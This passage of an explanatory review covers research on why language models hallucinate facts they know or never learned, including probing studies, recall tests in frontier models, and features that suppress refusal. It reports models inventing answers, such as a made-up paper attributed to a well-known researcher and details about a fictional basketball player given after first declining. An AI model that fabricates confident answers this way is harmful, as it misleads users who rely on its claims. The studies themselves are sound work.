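A model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to store it. Guo and Li, Wang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all see this as the theoretical case for retrieval, which gives a model access to a search engine or database. Their lower bounds apply to what a model stores in its parameters, so they don't limit answers based on facts it can read elsewhere.

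*T1* (2025) gives a formal example in which a model has to check sums of the form a + b = c, where a and b are below M. If the model must memorise the table of sums, the information it needs grows as M³, whereas with a calculator it needs none. Addition is an odd choice because sums are systematic facts, but the same reasoning applies to a telephone directory.

Retrieval moves the difficulty to finding the right document and reading it correctly. Wang and colleagues put many facts in a prompt and asked about one near the middle, using different words from the original. Errors increased with the number of facts, even though the answer was always in the prompt. They present this as an analogy to their theorem, not a test of it.

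A model also has to decide when to search. Searching only when confidence is low would save time, but in Guo and Li's optimum, some false statements have exactly the same confidence as facts, so the model would never check them. Programmers who use Bloom filters have a standard solution to the same problem. The program looks up every item the filter accepts in the full list, so a false match wastes a little time but doesn't cause an error. The equivalent for a language model is to look up obscure names, dates and references even when it seems sure of them.

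## 2024–2026: Errors about facts the model has learned

Language models sometimes make mistakes about facts they can state correctly elsewhere, as Hu and colleagues showed with questions about pairs of scientists. Most of the theories attribute hallucination to something the model lacks, such as a fact that wasn't in its training data or the memory to keep it. Looking a fact up also helps a model that has stored it but fails to produce it. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure how common these errors are and find what causes them.

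### Known answers that change with the prompt

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of general-knowledge questions. They asked each question six times, after three sample questions with correct answers. They counted a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and left out the rest. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt.

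One of the new prompts only asked for factual and precise answers. With it, the models still got 4–5% of the known questions wrong on one set and 8–12% on the other. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now answered "Arctic fox". When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, the error rates rose to 11–24%.

These are percentages of the known questions, so they don't show what share of all hallucinations occur despite knowledge. The request for accuracy also came with one sample question instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors, but missing facts can't have caused any of them.

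The researchers also tried adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1–3% of those on unknown ones. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because the models had already answered the known questions correctly under one prompt. The difference still matters in practice, since rewording a question doesn't help a model that never learned the answer.

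The increase in errors after wrong answers is expected if the model imitates writers, because earlier mistakes suggest a careless author. Imitation doesn't explain the errors after the prompt that asked for accuracy. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so it permits both kinds of error without predicting either.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

A model may also contain a fact that repeated attempts fail to bring out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three models of similar size, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared. They then measured knowledge by how well a score ranks the candidates:

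K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of the answer itself, or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

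One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers' illustration used two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, so there were eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, although the model hadn't produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

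On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never gave the correct answer but the probe ranked it first. Perfect hidden knowledge therefore accounts for about a sixth of the questions that the model always got wrong. For many of the others, the model may not have learned the answer.

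The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's own first choices, so the probe had no obvious reason to favour answers that the model never gives. Its results are therefore good evidence that the network contains relevant information. But ranking answers requires less information than recalling one, since picking one answer out of 16 takes 4 bits, while naming one of a million authors takes about 20. A model that has stored a fact imperfectly, as Wang and colleagues' theory of limited memory allows, could pick the correct answer from a list of 16 but fail to recall it.

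The results also fit Kalai and colleagues' theorem that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. But the theorem's classifier uses the probability the model gives to a statement, and by that measure Gemma also fails to recognise "Volvo Buses". The theorem doesn't cover whether a better classifier could be built from information in the same network.

### Recall in frontier models

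The largest test of recall, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It uses 2,150 Wikipedia facts to distinguish storing a fact from being able to use it. In the paper's terms, a model has encoded a fact if it can supply the missing name or date after reading the article up to that point, typically about 100 words. It knows the fact if it can answer four questions without the article. Two follow the order of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model makes eight attempts at each test and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

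The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without step-by-step reasoning and 11–12% with it. Facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall even with reasoning made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share in stronger models.

These criteria exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one of these tests, independently of the others. It will appear to have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but to know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the tests are equally hard. Real results aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller, but it still makes the 70% figure an unreliable estimate of how many errors come from poor recall. Even in a fairer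 comparison, which uses questions in the original order, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of these encoded facts, respectively. These results are evidence against blaming frontier models' trouble with rare Wikipedia facts on missing data or limited memory. Limited memory better explains smaller models' errors. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models hadn't encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

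The theory of limited memory could still be right if the article's text supplied information that the model had failed to store. A multiple-choice question also supplies information, which may be why models did no worse on reversed questions than on ordinary ones in that format. The best evidence against this explanation is the effect of reasoning, which adds no information from outside the model. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Some answers may have come from related facts, but none of the questions required several steps, and the models had probably stored most of the facts they recovered.

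None of this contradicts Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which ties hallucination to facts missing from the training text. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, so few of these facts are missing and the theorem's minimum error rate is close to zero. Errors of recall add to that minimum. The theorem therefore explains very few of the errors that frontier models make about Wikipedia's contents. It remains relevant to facts the model never saw, such as a stranger's birthday, because better recall can't supply them.

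### Familiar names and unknown details

When recall fails, a model can still decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that whether it declines depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to something a person can identify. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct details about it, and as unknown if every detail was wrong.

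Researchers found one feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to known names and another that responded to unknown ones. The first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the second to a non-existent song called "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished known from unknown songs, films, cities and basketball players.

The researchers then changed the activity of these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the feature for unknown names made the model refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from using that feature greatly reduced refusals. Amplifying the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model made up an answer about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, after first declining.

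The amplification was about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so it may have had effects that never occur in ordinary use. Refusals dropped when the researchers removed the feature, which is better evidence of what it normally does. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, although the model learned to refuse during post-training. The base model could therefore already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to have linked that ability to refusal. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that post-training can reduce hallucination. It need not conflict with Guo and Li's account, in which an ideal model gives some false statements exactly the same confidence as true ones. The features only distinguish between names, and a model can recognise a person without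 being able to tell their real birthday from a false one.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can cause hallucinations. Refusal is the model's default response, but features that respond to familiar names suppress it. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested detail, these features can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

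None of the theorems predicted this mechanism, but it could help explain some invented references, such as the non-existent paper that GPT-4.1 attributed to Ian Goodfellow, whose name is very familiar in AI. The mechanism explains the false meanings of "PGGB" less well, because an unfamiliar abbreviation should not have switched off the refusal. It is compatible with the theory that grading rewards guessing, since a developer who rewards attempted answers may train a model to switch off refusals too easily.

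### When false confidence appears

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find out when facts and hallucinations first appear. The training text was a set of biographies of 64,000 invented people, with six details about each, in varied wording. The researchers tested the models on wordings that were not in the training text.

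Learning took place in three stages. The model first learned how common each detail, such as a birthplace or employer, was in the whole population. It then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau it was learning to attend to a person's name when predicting a detail. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. The model learned facts about individuals only in the third stage.

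To detect false confidence, the researchers asked the model about 16,000 people who weren't in the training text. They compared its loss with that of an ideal guesser who knows only how common each answer is. With 365 equally likely birthdays, the ideal guesser's loss is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that puts half its probability on one arbitrary date has an average loss of about 9.5 bits. The real model's loss on strangers rose above the ideal guesser's soon after the plateau, at about the time it began to learn facts about the people in its data. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so low confidence gives some warning of a hallucination.

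This result counts against Kang and colleagues' blind guess, in which a model gives the most common answers when a question is unfamiliar. Ortega and colleagues' theory fits better, but only partly. Every biography in the training text came from an informed source, so a model that imitates the text should write about strangers as if it knew them. But a perfect imitator would still choose a stranger's birthday according to how common each date is overall, and would have no reason to favour one arbitrary date.

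A shortage of memory is also an unlikely cause. The network had 44 million parameters, not counting its table of token vectors. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for over 1,300 bits per person, far more than six details require.

The singleton theorem gives almost no guarantee here, because the training text covered everyone in the population many times. Yet for someone outside that population, the model could get details right only by luck. This is an extreme example of the mismatch between training text and users' questions that Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

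Zucchet and colleagues also trained the finished model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network with no attention lost facts in much the same way. The damage therefore seems to lie in the layers that store associations between names and details. There was no such collapse when a model was trained further on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This contrast helps explain why, in the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, a model lost access to known facts after prolonged training on unknown ones.

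### Knowledge and reasoning in medicine

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report that physicians attributed 64–72% of residual hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. Hu and colleagues' account, which blames faulty inference, predicts such errors, while theories based on missing facts are compatible with them but don't explain them. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, advises caution because the finding comes from one study and its particular test cases.

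Experts also often disagree about what kind of error they are looking at, which is another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues had seven medically trained annotators assess models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. Agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one timeline written by GPT-4o, one annotator objected to a missing gastric bypass, another to the treatment of earlier clinic visits, and a third to findings that appeared at the wrong point.

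The choice of task also affects the result. In that exercise the models received the case records and had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. Because the prompt already contained many of the necessary facts, missing knowledge should cause fewer errors than in a test of recall. An improvement from step-by-step reasoning also doesn't show that the original error was a reasoning error, because Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helps models recall single facts too.

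Giving a model the relevant facts can still remove most of its errors in some medical tasks. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions and produced 42 hallucinations, including wrong doses and invented drug interactions. With reference information about the drugs, it produced ten, eight of which concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. The reference information would also have helped if the model had learned the facts but couldn't recall them, so the improvement doesn't show that it had never learned them.
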